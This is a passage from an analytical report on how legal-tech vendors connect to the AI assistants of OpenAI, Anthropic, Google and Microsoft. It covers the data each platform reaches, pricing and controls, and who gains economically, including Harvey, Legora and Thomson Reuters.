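| Intapp | Plugin | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Ironclad | Plugin | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Laurel | Plugin | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| LegalZoom | Plugin | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Litera | Plugin | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
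| NetDocuments | Plugin | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Relativity | Plugin | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Clio | Plugin for Codex | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| UniCourt | Plugin | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Courtroom5 | Plugin | Listed | Listed | Listed |

OpenAI and Ambrogi named 16 of these vendors in September, all except UniCourt and Courtroom5. Microsoft's list includes 11 of the 16, counting Thomson Reuters, which appears through its HighQ product. Anthropic's list includes nine and Google's includes eight. Courtroom5 is also on all three lists, and UniCourt is on none.

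Google's total depends on the version of its press release. The copy that the law firm Weil posted, Google Cloud (2026), lists LexisNexis where other versions list Legora, which would reduce the count to seven. Legora is almost certainly right, because it appears on Google's product page and Artificial Lawyer's *Google Launches Gemini Enterprise for Legal* (2026) quotes executives of both companies on the connection. Weil's copy also omits one of the consulting partners, so it may be an earlier draft.

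The counts for Anthropic and Google are probably too low by now. Anthropic's list is five months older than Microsoft's, and vendors have had time to add connections since. A launch list can also omit products that already work on the platform, so a vendor's absence from one is much weaker evidence than its presence. For example, LexisNexis isn't among Microsoft's 25 partners, but its Protégé assistant is available in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Teams, according to LexisNexis' *As Microsoft Build 2026 Unveils the Frontier Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026).

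The rivals' lists may also help identify the plugins OpenAI didn't name. Docusign, known for electronic signatures, and Solve Intelligence, which makes patent software, are on all three lists but not among the 18 vendors, so both are sensible guesses.

### The same vendor, but not always the same data

A vendor can appear on every platform but give access to different data on each. The clearest example is Thomson Reuters, whose connector leads to CoCounsel Legal on Claude and to HighQ, the file-sharing software, on Gemini and Copilot.

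Google's press release names Thomson Reuters but not the product. ComplexDiscovery found HighQ in the accompanying blog post, listed under primary law and research, where a reader could easily mistake it for a legal database. Thomson Reuters describes the HighQ connection as read-only, and it does not give Gemini users access to Westlaw.

ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers* reported that Claude could connect to CoCounsel Legal, Westlaw and Practical Law. Claude's access to the last two is probably indirect, because LawSites describes a single connector to CoCounsel Legal, which draws on 1.9 billion documents from Westlaw and Practical Law.

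On Gemini, as on ChatGPT, Relativity keeps the analysis of evidence in its own product. Legora's connection to Gemini is available only to approved customers of both companies and covers only some of Legora's functions. Its answers link back to Legora for the sources.

Availability also differs by platform. When Google launched its product, Everlaw's connector was in a private test, though Everlaw expected to open it to all joint customers within weeks. *Everlaw and Microsoft Copilot Announce New MCP Integration* (Sullivan, 2026) announced that Everlaw's Copilot connection was available to customers on 2 September. The ChatGPT plugin came 15 days later. A legal team that relied only on the partner lists could have bought Gemini in August and found that it couldn't yet reach the team's evidence in Everlaw.

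### CourtListener and Descrybe from May to October

| Date in 2026 | CourtListener | Descrybe |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Claude; instructions for ChatGPT | Claude |
| 2 July | | ChatGPT's App Directory |
| 25 August | Gemini Enterprise for Legal | |
| 2 September | | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| 17 September | ChatGPT plugin | Plugin for ChatGPT Enterprise |
| 15 October | | Microsoft's Copilot for Legal |

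CourtListener's announcement for ChatGPT came eighteen weeks after its announcement for Claude, but Free Law Project had already published instructions for using the service with ChatGPT by the day of the Claude launch. In July, Lissner (2026) described the May release in *For 30 Days, We're Doubling Free and Member Access* as a tool for "AI assistants like Claude and ChatGPT". Claude users got the easier setup first because CourtListener was already in Anthropic's directory.

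The later announcements show that a vendor with an MCP server can support a new platform with little extra work. Whiston wrote about Gemini in August and Dahlberg wrote about ChatGPT in September, and they suggest the same three uses in nearly the same words. Both assistants call the same server, so a lawyer who switches between them searches the same cases with the same CourtListener account.

Gemini users can add CourtListener from a connector directory. To use it within Google's legal product, they first have to ask Google for access, according to Free Law Project. The organisation had announced nothing for Microsoft Copilot by early December. Copilot customers might still be able to connect manually, because CourtListener's server accepts any MCP client, but they would have to check whether their firm's administrators allow it.

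Descrybe connected to Microsoft before it announced its ChatGPT Enterprise plugin. It also has a connection to Perplexity, an AI search company, but isn't on Google's list. In its September release, Descrybe (2026) says it chose to work with several platforms so that lawyers don't have to adopt one company's AI interface to use its research tools.

Microsoft publishes the Descrybe connector for Copilot and leaves it on for every organisation unless an administrator turns it off. Users find it in a menu of sources and connect without manual setup. This may help Descrybe, since many lawyers will only try a research tool if it is in software they already use. A firm that doesn't want its lawyers sending questions about client matters to a company it hasn't vetted may need its IT department to find and block the connector.

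In Copilot, Cowork, Microsoft's assistant for longer tasks, can also look up the law through Descrybe and write the results into a Word document. Descrybe supplies the same research on the other platforms, but what users can do with the results depends on the assistant.

### Legal sources beyond the shared plugins

The largest difference in sources is OpenAI's own legal search index. None of the three rivals announced one with its legal product. Claude and Gemini can reach case law through CourtListener, which is also where OpenAI gets its case law, so the court decisions are much the same. But because OpenAI has its own copy, it can improve the search without waiting for a vendor.

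The rivals offer some sources that no known ChatGPT plugin provides. Legal Data Hunter, a research service on both Anthropic's and Microsoft's lists, claims more than 31 million documents from over 160 jurisdictions. OpenAI's index covers only US law, so a firm with clients in Brazil and Poland may find Legal Data Hunter more useful. The firm would need to check the coverage of each country first, because the 160 can include jurisdictions with only a handful of statutes.

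Microsoft also has Bloomberg Law as a partner, and LexisNexis offers Protégé in Copilot. Bloomberg Law owns BCite and LexisNexis owns Shepard's, the two major citators that lawyers have no known way to use from ChatGPT. The companies' presence in Copilot doesn't confirm that either citator works there, but a firm that wants one in its AI assistant could reasonably ask Microsoft's partners first.

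### Microsoft's place in Word

Lawyers write most of their contracts and briefs in Word, and Microsoft can add AI functions there so they don't have to open another program. When Copilot for Legal revises a clause, Word keeps the document's formatting and records the edit as an ordinary tracked change, which the other side's lawyer can accept or reject. Copilot can also draft from a firm's approved precedents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system.

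Selected customers tested Microsoft's contract tool, Legal Agent, for six months. Microsoft says more than 1,800 users generated nearly 100,000 edits and kept about seven in ten. That is around 55 edits per user, or two a week. One long contract can easily need 55 edits, so many users probably tried the tool on only an agreement or two. The share they kept is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many necessary edits the tool missed.

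Anthropic also released a test version of Claude for Word in April, with contract review as its first example. By May, Claude could carry information between Word, Outlook, Excel and PowerPoint, so a lawyer who had marked up a contract didn't have to explain the changes again when asking for a cover email. Microsoft's advantage is therefore mostly convenience. Its customers already have the program and the company account, whereas a firm has to buy Claude separately and get its IT department to approve it.

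### Price, controls and model quality

Published prices are little help in choosing between the four assistants. Anthropic opened its legal features to existing paying customers (Quartz, 2026), and Microsoft did the same for Copilot customers worldwide. Google published no price at launch. Firms pay vendors such as Everlaw separately, so the difference in cost depends mostly on which assistant a firm has already bought.

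Google Cloud's *Purpose-built to streamline legal work* makes an unusual argument about cost, explaining that Gemini sends high-volume administrative work to cheap, fast models and keeps the most capable ones for complex analysis. This could save money on a review of 5,000 routine leases, but the cheaper model may miss a strange termination clause in one of them. ComplexDiscovery sensibly advises buyers to ask whether they can see and override the choice of model.

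Google and OpenAI make similar basic promises about confidentiality. Google doesn't train its models on customers' data, and OpenAI excludes business accounts from training by default. Google's connectors apply the permissions of the system they connect to, as the main plugins for ChatGPT do. Google goes further in some technical controls. Its Standard and Plus editions let customers manage the encryption keys for their data and choose where Google stores it. The choice of location may be decisive for a firm whose client requires its documents to stay in Germany.

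Google also tells buyers that ethical walls "hold automatically" through its connectors. This is true only of walls the firm has set up in each connected product, as with ChatGPT. ComplexDiscovery points out that no single platform's log covers an assistant's work across a firm's document, contract and evidence systems. A firm investigating a leak would have to combine logs from several vendors, whichever assistant it used.

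Model quality is the hardest difference to judge. OpenAI has published benchmark scores for Astra for Law, but Microsoft has released no results on an independent legal benchmark, only internal evaluations that rated more than 85% of its edits relevant. A legal research benchmark also wouldn't show which product is better at revising a lease in Word.

The underlying models may also be more similar than the separate brands imply. In April, Artificial Lawyer's *Microsoft Copilot Specifically Targets Lawyers With New Capabilities* (2026) observed that competing ways to review documents in Word all relied to some degree on the same foundation models. A firm can learn more from testing the assistants on its own work than from the launch announcements. It could give each assistant the same 20 questions from closed matters, with the same plugins connected, and have a lawyer mark the answers without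 knowing which assistant wrote them.

### Exclusive terms and early access

There is no public sign that any of the 18 vendors has agreed to work only with OpenAI. Intapp, Laurel, Clio and UniCourt are missing from all three rivals' launch lists, but they may have connections that those lists don't show. Everlaw has gone furthest in working with other AI products, announcing links to Google, Microsoft, Harvey and CoCounsel Legal on a single day in August. By its own count, 93 of the 200 highest-earning US law firms use its software, and those firms are unlikely to settle on one AI assistant.

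Most of the restrictions apply to customers. OpenAI began with selected law firms, and Google began with a preview. Microsoft limited its contract tool to customers with Copilot licences who were in Frontier, its early-access programme, according to its notice to administrators, *MC1388706* (2026). None of these restrictions stopped a vendor from connecting its product to a rival's assistant.

Some platforms got a product earlier than others. Claude had CoCounsel Legal in May, four months before Thomson Reuters previewed the ChatGPT connector. Microsoft 365 Copilot had Harvey from 16 June, when Harvey (2026) released the connection in the United States. Lawyers could ask Harvey questions from a Copilot chat and use documents they had stored in Harvey. Exclusive deals could explain these head starts, but the order in which the vendors' engineers did the work would explain them just as well.

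Other features are available on only one platform because they depend on it. In November, Legora added a search across Microsoft 365 and let a company's employees send requests to the legal department through Microsoft Teams, according to Bar & Bench's *Legora announces integration with Microsoft Teams and agentic search across Microsoft 365*. Legora could build something similar for another chat program, but it would be of little use to a company whose employees spend the day in Teams. Platform dependence explains Clio's Vincent plugin less well, because searching case law and client matters doesn't require Codex, a tool for programmers.

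## Who gains when legal products run inside ChatGPT

A law firm that uses a plugin usually pays both OpenAI and the vendor. Observers disagree about how the companies will divide the money in the long run. Some argue that the owners of scarce data will gain most, because ChatGPT can't do serious legal work without it. Others argue that OpenAI will gain at the vendors' expense, because it will control the product where lawyers start their work. OpenAI describes its legal index as a complement to the content that publishers license. If so, both sides could gain.

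### Owners of scarce data

Data owners would gain if ChatGPT needs their data to give a good answer and the data stays behind their login, because customers would then keep paying for it. In that case, a better model would help them. An associate might run ten searches a day in a research database, while an AI assistant working for the same associate could run hundreds, making the subscription harder for the firm to give up.

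A vendor that sells only access to public case law is offering Astra for Law's users something they already have, because OpenAI has its own copy of the decisions. Free Law Project can accept this because it is a nonprofit, but Descrybe needs paying customers. Descrybe can charge for the structure and summaries it has added with the help of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could process its own index the same way. Court dockets are probably a safer business, because someone has to keep collecting the new filings.

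Publishers' editorial content is much better protected. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware held that Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright. Ross had copied more than 2,000 of the summaries that Westlaw's editors attach to decisions and used them to train a competing search tool. The ruling doesn't settle what OpenAI may do, because Ross appealed and the judge noted that its tool was not generative AI, but it does give OpenAI a reason to buy a licence or avoid using the content.

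It is harder to judge whether OpenAI needs these legal products. Legal technology investor Zack Abramowitz wrote in June 2025 that more and more lawyers were calling OpenAI's Deep Research the best research product on the market (quoted on the blog Centennial Man, 2025). By his account, they used it even where their firms had not approved it. Deep Research worked mainly from the open web, without Westlaw's editorial notes. Because Abramowitz invests in the industry and was reporting conversations, his account is weak evidence of the product's quality, though it is better evidence of lawyers' habits.

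In OpenAI's own test, however, Astra for Law failed 46% of the research questions even though it had the index. Editorial content might have prevented some of those failures, but the test can't show how many. Thomson Reuters could find out by giving the same model the same questions with and without the company's citator and practice guides. If the difference is large, Thomson Reuters has a lot to sell. Thomson Reuters (2026) counts 1.4 billion "validity signals" in KeyCite, and OpenAI would need years to build an equivalent by hand.

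The company is relying on more than its content. In March, Thomson Reuters (2026) told customers that "models are table stakes" and that the system around the model made the difference. Five months later it launched its own model, Thomson 1.0. The team behind it joined through the 2024 purchase of Safe Sign Technologies, a British start-up, according to The Global Legal Post's *Thomson Reuters launches first proprietary LLM to take on legal AI startups*. The company had so far trained the model on less than 10% of its content.

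By launching its own model, Thomson Reuters is betting that a general model with access to the right content won't be enough. That is slightly odd for a content owner, which would do very well if the right content were all that a general model lacked. The launch makes more sense as insurance. CoCounsel Legal depends on Anthropic's software, and a publisher with its own model can turn to it if a supplier raises prices or becomes a competitor. In its press release, Thomson Reuters (2026) stresses that it fully owns and controls the model, and that training and running it cost a fraction of what comparable frontier models cost.

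There is some reason to doubt that a specialist model can keep up with general ones. Harvey once had its own model, but by 2025 general models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all beaten it on Harvey's own benchmark, according to Sacra's *Glean for law*, and Harvey switched to combining off-the-shelf models. Thomson Reuters found a "meaningful uplift" in its model over the open-source model it started from, but that doesn't show how it compares with GPT-6 Astra. Joel Hron, who runs AI at the company, told SiliconANGLE that Thomson Reuters has a different aim from the large labs because it only has to lead in law.

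Thomson Reuters may also sell the model itself. Hron described early talks with large law firms and corporations about direct access, including firms that want to train the model further on their own data, according to LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson* (2026). Thomson Reuters would then compete with OpenAI as a model supplier, in addition to supplying legal sources.

LexisNexis has handled its content more cautiously. It has built on OpenAI's models since February 2025, when Artificial Lawyer reported their partnership, but it has no known ChatGPT plugin. In June 2025, it agreed to supply case law and Shepard's citations inside Harvey, in which the venture arm of its parent company, RELX, had invested. A publisher can therefore buy OpenAI's technology without offering its library in ChatGPT, and license that library to an assistant in which it has a financial interest.

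### Who owns a firm's files

A law firm's own files meet the first two premises, since they are private and require a login. But the scarce data belongs to the firm and its clients, and iManage or NetDocuments only stores it. If ChatGPT makes old deal documents more useful, the firm gains first, because it can draft faster or advise better than a rival that has done fewer deals.

The vendor gains mainly because switching document systems is difficult. A firm that switches has to transfer millions of files with their versions, permissions and ethical walls intact, then retrain everyone. NetDocuments already charges more to let an AI assistant search the whole repository, which only its higher ndMAX Enterprise tier allows. This is about the clearest case among the plugins of a vendor using the demand for data in ChatGPT to sell a more expensive product.

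Even vendors with indispensable data have to worry about how they charge for it. On a client panel described in Legal IT Insider's *Legal AI is dead. Long live Legal AI?*, Isabel Parker, chief innovation officer at White & Case, predicted that within a year a single partner would use AI agents to complete the due diligence on a merger without any associates. The forecast is bold, and law firms like to look advanced in front of clients. But if even half the associates disappear from such work, a vendor that charges per lawyer loses subscriptions while its data gets more use than ever. It would have to charge for searches or documents instead, and customers used to a flat price may resist.

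### Where lawyers start work

OpenAI would gain if lawyers got into the habit of starting their work in ChatGPT. They would see less of the vendor's own software and might care less about which vendor supplied the answer. OpenAI could then favour one vendor over another, or build the function itself and keep the whole fee.

Few figures show where lawyers start their work. In 2025, Gina Lynch, the chief knowledge and innovation officer at the law firm Paul, Weiss, called Harvey "totally embedded in the workday of our lawyers". Her firm is a Harvey customer, and someone responsible for a firm's tools has good reason to describe them as a success. The lawyers Abramowitz heard from had gone to OpenAI on their own. Many others start in Word or Outlook, where Microsoft and Anthropic now offer assistants. So lawyers may well come to start their work in an AI assistant other than ChatGPT.

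It would still hurt a vendor if lawyers stopped opening its product directly. Everlaw can show a litigator a new feature, suggest an upgrade and see where she gets stuck while she is using its own interface. If ChatGPT calls Everlaw for her, the company receives little more than a request for documents. It doesn't see the surrounding conversation, which may contain the best clue to what she needed.

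Much legal work doesn't suit a conversation, which limits how far these products can move into ChatGPT. A team of reviewers marking 50,000 documents as relevant or privileged needs Everlaw's own screens, and an administrator setting up an ethical wall needs to see all of it. The people who choose these products are also seldom the ones typing into ChatGPT. A firm's management signs a contract with the vendor, usually for a year or more, and pays it directly. That contract would continue even if OpenAI removed the plugin. OpenAI therefore has much less power over these vendors than an app store has over sellers whose payments it handles.

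OpenAI could also build what the vendors sell, as it has done with case law. Briefly's *Inside the battle in legal tech to 'OpenAI-proof' its business* recounts how OpenAI revived fears about the future of legal start-ups by publishing a description of its internal business tools, including a contract helper. But OpenAI had not released the tools, and making a contract helper for one company's legal department is much easier than selling and supporting one for thousands of others, each with its own approval rules.

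Vendors have some protection because they supply several platforms at once. If OpenAI treated Relativity badly, Relativity could withdraw its plugin and tell customers to use Claude or Copilot. This threat is stronger when users can't get the same data elsewhere. A firm normally has one document management system, so if its files are in iManage, an assistant that loses iManage is of little use to it, even if the assistant supports many other document systems. Court decisions are available from CourtListener, Descrybe, Clio and OpenAI itself, so most users would hardly be affected by losing any one of them.

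When Anthropic launched Claude for Legal in May, LawSites described companies such as Harvey, Relativity and Everlaw as betting that they would do better inside Claude's ecosystem than outside it. Each company has a clear reason to make that bet, because a vendor that stays out loses customers to competitors that join, and lawyers would still use the assistant without it. But if every vendor joins, they make the assistants a more attractive place for lawyers to start their work, which is the outcome vendors have most reason to fear.

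The research firm Gartner took a calmer view in a note published the day after that launch. Gartner called the launch a significant turning point but said Claude "is not a substitute for the existing legal technology stack", as quoted in LawFuel's *Anthropic's Legal Plug-Ins Signal a New Era for Legaltech*. Gartner sells advice to companies that buy software and companies that make it, so a message of gradual change suits its customers.

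### Harvey and Legora as customers and competitors

OpenAI's claim to complement specialist providers depends on a division of labour in which it supplies general reasoning and public law, while they supply licensed content, client data and software for particular tasks. An improvement in either side's contribution makes the other's more useful. At launch, OpenAI presented Astra for Law as a foundation for both law firms and legal technology companies.

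Running inside ChatGPT suits iManage and Relativity because OpenAI doesn't sell a document management system or an e-discovery platform. It suits Harvey and Legora poorly because they buy OpenAI's models and sell lawyers an assistant for research, drafting and document review, which Astra for Law also does in ChatGPT. It is still unclear whether Harvey and Legora have plugins too, but if they do, they would be supplying functions to a competing product.

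If a large law firm buys Harvey, OpenAI receives only what Harvey pays for the model, and only when Harvey uses an OpenAI model. If the firm instead buys ChatGPT Enterprise and gets access to Astra for Law, OpenAI receives the whole subscription and Harvey receives nothing. A firm could buy both, as some large firms already run several assistants, but the budgets overlap. Since 17 November, every Enterprise customer has been able to ask for Astra for Law, including the corporate legal departments that Harvey also sells to.

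OpenAI has its own reasons not to drive these companies away. It was Harvey's first investor, so it profits if Harvey becomes more valuable. It also competes with Anthropic for the vendors' business. Anthropic's Claude was already the favoured model behind legal technology products before May, according to Bloomberg Government, and every vendor that moves to Astra for Law takes revenue from Anthropic. OpenAI's November announcement relied on benchmarks that Harvey had helped to create, which is useful publicity for both companies.

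Harvey can change models, and it sends different work to different ones. Anthropic's marketplace page, *Legal AI platform*, markets Harvey as "Powered by Claude", while OpenAI features Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, praising the drafts that GPT-6 Astra produces from more context. Harvey therefore depends on the large labs as a group. That protects it from a price rise by OpenAI, but all the labs now sell their own legal tools. Newcomer's *Harvey & Legora in a Land-Grab Race for Dominance of Legal AI* describes the fear that ChatGPT and Claude will eventually take both companies' business.

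A better model can both help and threaten specialist legal products. Legora tested GPT-6 Astra by having it check every figure in a set of draft accounts against the underlying records. The model worked through 41 documents in one run and found all four errors that Legora had planted, including a £500,000 gap in a revenue note, according to Artificial Lawyer. It improved on the previous model by nearly 40% on this task, but by an average of only about 3% across Legora's benchmark. The average is more useful because Legora chose the example for a post that OpenAI published. It suggests that one new model doesn't suddenly make a specialist product obsolete or much better.

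The accounting test also reflects Legora's expansion into audit, tax, compliance and risk, where it would be less exposed to any one lab's legal launch. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, by Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, similarly reads Harvey as building a platform with its own ecosystem and considers "legal chatbot" too narrow a description. Both are academics, and Roberts also founded an AI company, Dragonfly Thinking. If they are right, Harvey wants other vendors to connect to it much as they connect to ChatGPT.

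Activant Capital's *Legal AI* (2026) argues that a legal AI company's protection from competitors comes from outside the model. Activant has an interest in this view because it is an investment firm and would have trouble raising money for legal start-ups if its investors disagreed. An anonymous innovation director at a large law firm, whom Sacra interviewed for Asplund's *Director of Innovation at large law firm on why firms adopt Harvey*, is a better source. The director reported that large firms choose Harvey over Legora mostly because of client pressure and the brand. Clients ask for Harvey by name, as they once insisted on particular e-discovery platforms.

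That advantage is unusual because the client influences the purchase without using the product. It may also be fragile, because the director attributed it to the brand and not to a better product. A company's legal department that gets Astra for Law through its own ChatGPT Enterprise account could start asking its law firms to use Astra instead.

Cost could push buyers the same way. Duke University's *How Harvey and Claude Are Reshaping Legal Tech* (2026) observes that organisations can get sophisticated results from a standalone model at a fraction of the price. It also makes the case for paying more, because a university with a hospital system may need the security and specialised software that Harvey adds to the model. A small firm with ordinary commercial work may find the extra software hard to justify.

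### Thomson Reuters' partner network

Thomson Reuters is a vendor to ChatGPT and also runs its own partner network. *Building a Legal AI Partner Ecosystem on Standards the Profession Demands* (Speroni, June 2026) describes connections that bring outside data into CoCounsel Legal and others that put CoCounsel's functions into other companies' products. Camillo Speroni runs partnerships at Thomson Reuters, so the account is a sales pitch, but it specifies who supplies what.

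| Partner | What the partner sells | What the connection does |
|---|---|---|
| DeepJudge | Search across a firm's documents | Brings a firm's past work into CoCounsel |
| Smokeball | Practice management for smaller firms | Brings matter documents into CoCounsel in bulk |
| Litify | Practice management | Brings matter files into CoCounsel |
| Box and Dropbox | File storage | Bring stored documents into CoCounsel |
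| Anita | German legal research | Adds German legal content to CoCounsel |
| DealCloser | Software for managing transactions | Puts CoCounsel's document review inside DealCloser |
| Supio | Software for personal injury cases | Puts research based on Westlaw inside Supio's agent |
| Sterne Kessler | Legal services, as a patent law firm | Helped build a patent analysis tool for CoCounsel |

Most of these connections bring outside data into Thomson Reuters' software. The company is asking Smokeball and DeepJudge to let lawyers use their data there, just as OpenAI asks iManage to let lawyers use its data in ChatGPT. When CoCounsel connected to Claude in May, David Wong, Thomson Reuters' chief product officer, described CoCounsel as the system at the centre of legal work. OpenAI would like ChatGPT to have that role. The two companies complement each other as long as OpenAI lacks Westlaw's content,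 but they compete to be the first tool a lawyer turns to each day.

DeepJudge searches a firm's documents for CoCounsel and, since September, for its competitor ChatGPT. This is a comfortable position for a small company, because it gets paid for the search whichever assistant the firm prefers. The risk is that the maker of either assistant decides to search the firm's documents itself.

Supio gets Westlaw-based research inside its own product, and no known ChatGPT plugin clearly provides such research. Thomson Reuters seems more willing to share its content with a specialist in injury claims than with a general assistant that could replace CoCounsel. The two companies may also have had longer to negotiate terms.

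The arrangement with Sterne Kessler is different because the partner is a law firm. Its lawyers worked with Thomson Reuters' engineers to build software that applies the firm's method for deciding whether an invention qualifies for a patent. Other patent lawyers who use CoCounsel, including the firm's competitors, can now use the tool. Speroni doesn't mention what the firm received in return. It presumably gained some prestige, and perhaps money, but it shared some of the knowledge that made it different. A firm that builds a private tool in ChatGPT Enterprise, as Sullivan & Cromwell did, can keep its method to itself.

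Thomson Reuters also faces a legal risk. A California law firm has accused it of breaking antitrust law by buying Casetext, an AI research company, for $650 million and then closing its platform to remove a rival to Westlaw, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal*. CoCounsel began at Casetext, so Thomson Reuters kept at least part of what it bought. If the plaintiff is right, some of Westlaw's strength comes from having fewer competitors, and OpenAI's arrival matters more to customers than a comparison of features would suggest.

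### Jason Boehmig and Ironclad

Jason Boehmig, OpenAI's general manager for the legal industry, trained as a corporate lawyer at Fenwick & West, co-founded Ironclad in 2014 and was its chief executive until April 2025, according to Maldonado's *OpenAI enters the legal market with the signing of Ironclad co-founder*. Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Hires Ironclad Co-Founder Jason Boehmig as Tech Giant Moves Into Legaltech* reports that Ironclad had reached a valuation of $3.2 billion. Ironclad is private, so outsiders can't look up who owns its shares. Founders usually keep some shares when they step down, and Boehmig may well have done so.

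Ironclad and OpenAI had been doing business for years. Ironclad built its contract review and editing functions on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI used Ironclad for its own contracts, as Legal IT Insider noted when OpenAI hired him. He therefore knows firsthand what it is like to depend on OpenAI as a supplier, which other vendors might find reassuring.

Competitors such as Juro and Docusign have more reason to worry about whether OpenAI will treat their plugins as well as Ironclad's. There is no public sign that it has favoured Ironclad, whose plugin has an ordinary page in the directory. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by publishing how it chooses the plugins it promotes, and by having someone other than Boehmig decide on contract software.

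His experience is also relevant to whether OpenAI will build the vendors' functions itself. He runs OpenAI's legal business and spent a decade building contract software, so he would know how to make a competing product and how long that would take.

### Share prices, valuations and revenue

Investors reacted to AI companies' legal tools before there was much evidence of lost business. On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released a legal plugin for Claude that could review contracts and sort confidentiality agreements. Shares of several companies that sell legal information or services fell sharply on 3 February.

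| Date | Company | Change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Docusign | Shares fell about 12% after OpenAI described its internal contract tool | Market reaction |
| 3 February 2026 | Thomson Reuters | Shares fell about 16% | Market reaction |
| 3 February 2026 | RELX, owner of LexisNexis | Shares fell about 14% | Market reaction |
| 3 February 2026 | Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher | Shares fell about 13% | Market reaction |
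| 3 February 2026 | LegalZoom | Shares fell about 20% | Market reaction |
| March 2026 | Legora | Valuation reached $5.55 billion, from $1.8 billion five months earlier | Private investors' expectations |
| September 2026 | Harvey | Valuation reached $15.5 billion, from $11 billion in March | Private investors' expectations |
| August to September 2026 | Harvey | Annualised revenue rose from $350 million to more than $400 million | Revenue |

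The plugin that set off the February fall contained instructions for legal tasks but no library of case law or treatises, so it could hardly have replaced Westlaw that week. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect over many years, so investors may have been reacting to what Anthropic would do next. General worry about AI and software companies also played a part, and advertising and data companies fell the same day. The drop therefore doesn't show how much investors expected one legal plugin to cost Thomson Reuters.

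Two days later, Thomson Reuters reported that its organic revenue, which excludes acquisitions and currency changes, had grown 7% in 2025. It forecast growth of 7.5% to 8% for 2026. The 2025 result predates Anthropic's plugin, so it can't show whether customers would leave afterward. The forecast is more relevant, but the company has an incentive to sound confident.

The September launch seems to have caused less alarm. Reuters covered it that day without mentioning any fall in the shares of legal publishers, including its own parent company. It would probably have reported a large fall if one had happened before the story ran. A smaller reaction would not show that investors thought the launch harmless, since they had already seen legal products from Anthropic and Google and may have expected this one.

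Harvey's figures come closer to measuring actual business. Its annualised revenue was $350 million in early August, according to *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). By 9 September, that revenue had passed $400 million and Harvey had more than 3,000 customers, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). The August figure may have been a few weeks old or calculated differently, so the growth rate is uncertain. But Harvey was clearly still growing four months after Anthropic began selling similar functions to its ordinary customers.

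All of this came before Astra for Law, though only by eight days, so the figures can't show how OpenAI's legal product affected Harvey. They do show how much business Harvey has to lose. Its customers pay an average of roughly $130,000 a year, and many of them could get an assistant from OpenAI or Anthropic through an account they already have. Investors valued Harvey at $15.5 billion, about 39 times its yearly revenue, which makes sense only if they expect it to grow several times larger while the labs compete with it. *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Harvey also bought Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking what models produce.

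Legora's valuation tripled in the five months to March (Smart Legal AI, 2026). That period includes the February fall in publishers' shares, so private investors were paying more for companies that build on other people's models while stock market investors were paying less for companies that own legal content. This is nearly the opposite of what the argument from scarce data predicts. The comparison is rough, because a few willing investors set a start-up's valuation, often on special terms, while anyone can sell a listed share.

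Clio's purchase of vLex is the best evidence that legal content is still worth a great deal. Clio agreed in June 2025 to pay $1 billion in cash and shares, and completed the deal that November. It already had the business records of many small and medium-sized firms but lacked legal content. Clio could have used free court decisions for the United States, but assembling a comparable library for other countries would have taken years.

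Clio's $1 billion purchase of vLex included paying customers, engineers and Vincent as well as a legal library, and the announced price doesn't separate them. Clio may have paid mainly for the chance to combine the library with its own client records, since the combination is harder for OpenAI to copy than either part alone. Clio then put Vincent into Codex, which suggests it expects to keep charging for access to both.

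Neither OpenAI nor the vendors appear to have published how many lawyers use the plugins or how many customers have cancelled subscriptions because of them. Any cancellations could take years to appear, because law firms often sign multi-year contracts for research and document management products. A firm that decided in October 2026 that ChatGPT had made one of these products unnecessary might keep paying for it until 2028. Vendors will know sooner, from how often customers log in to the vendors' own products and how hard they bargain over renewals.
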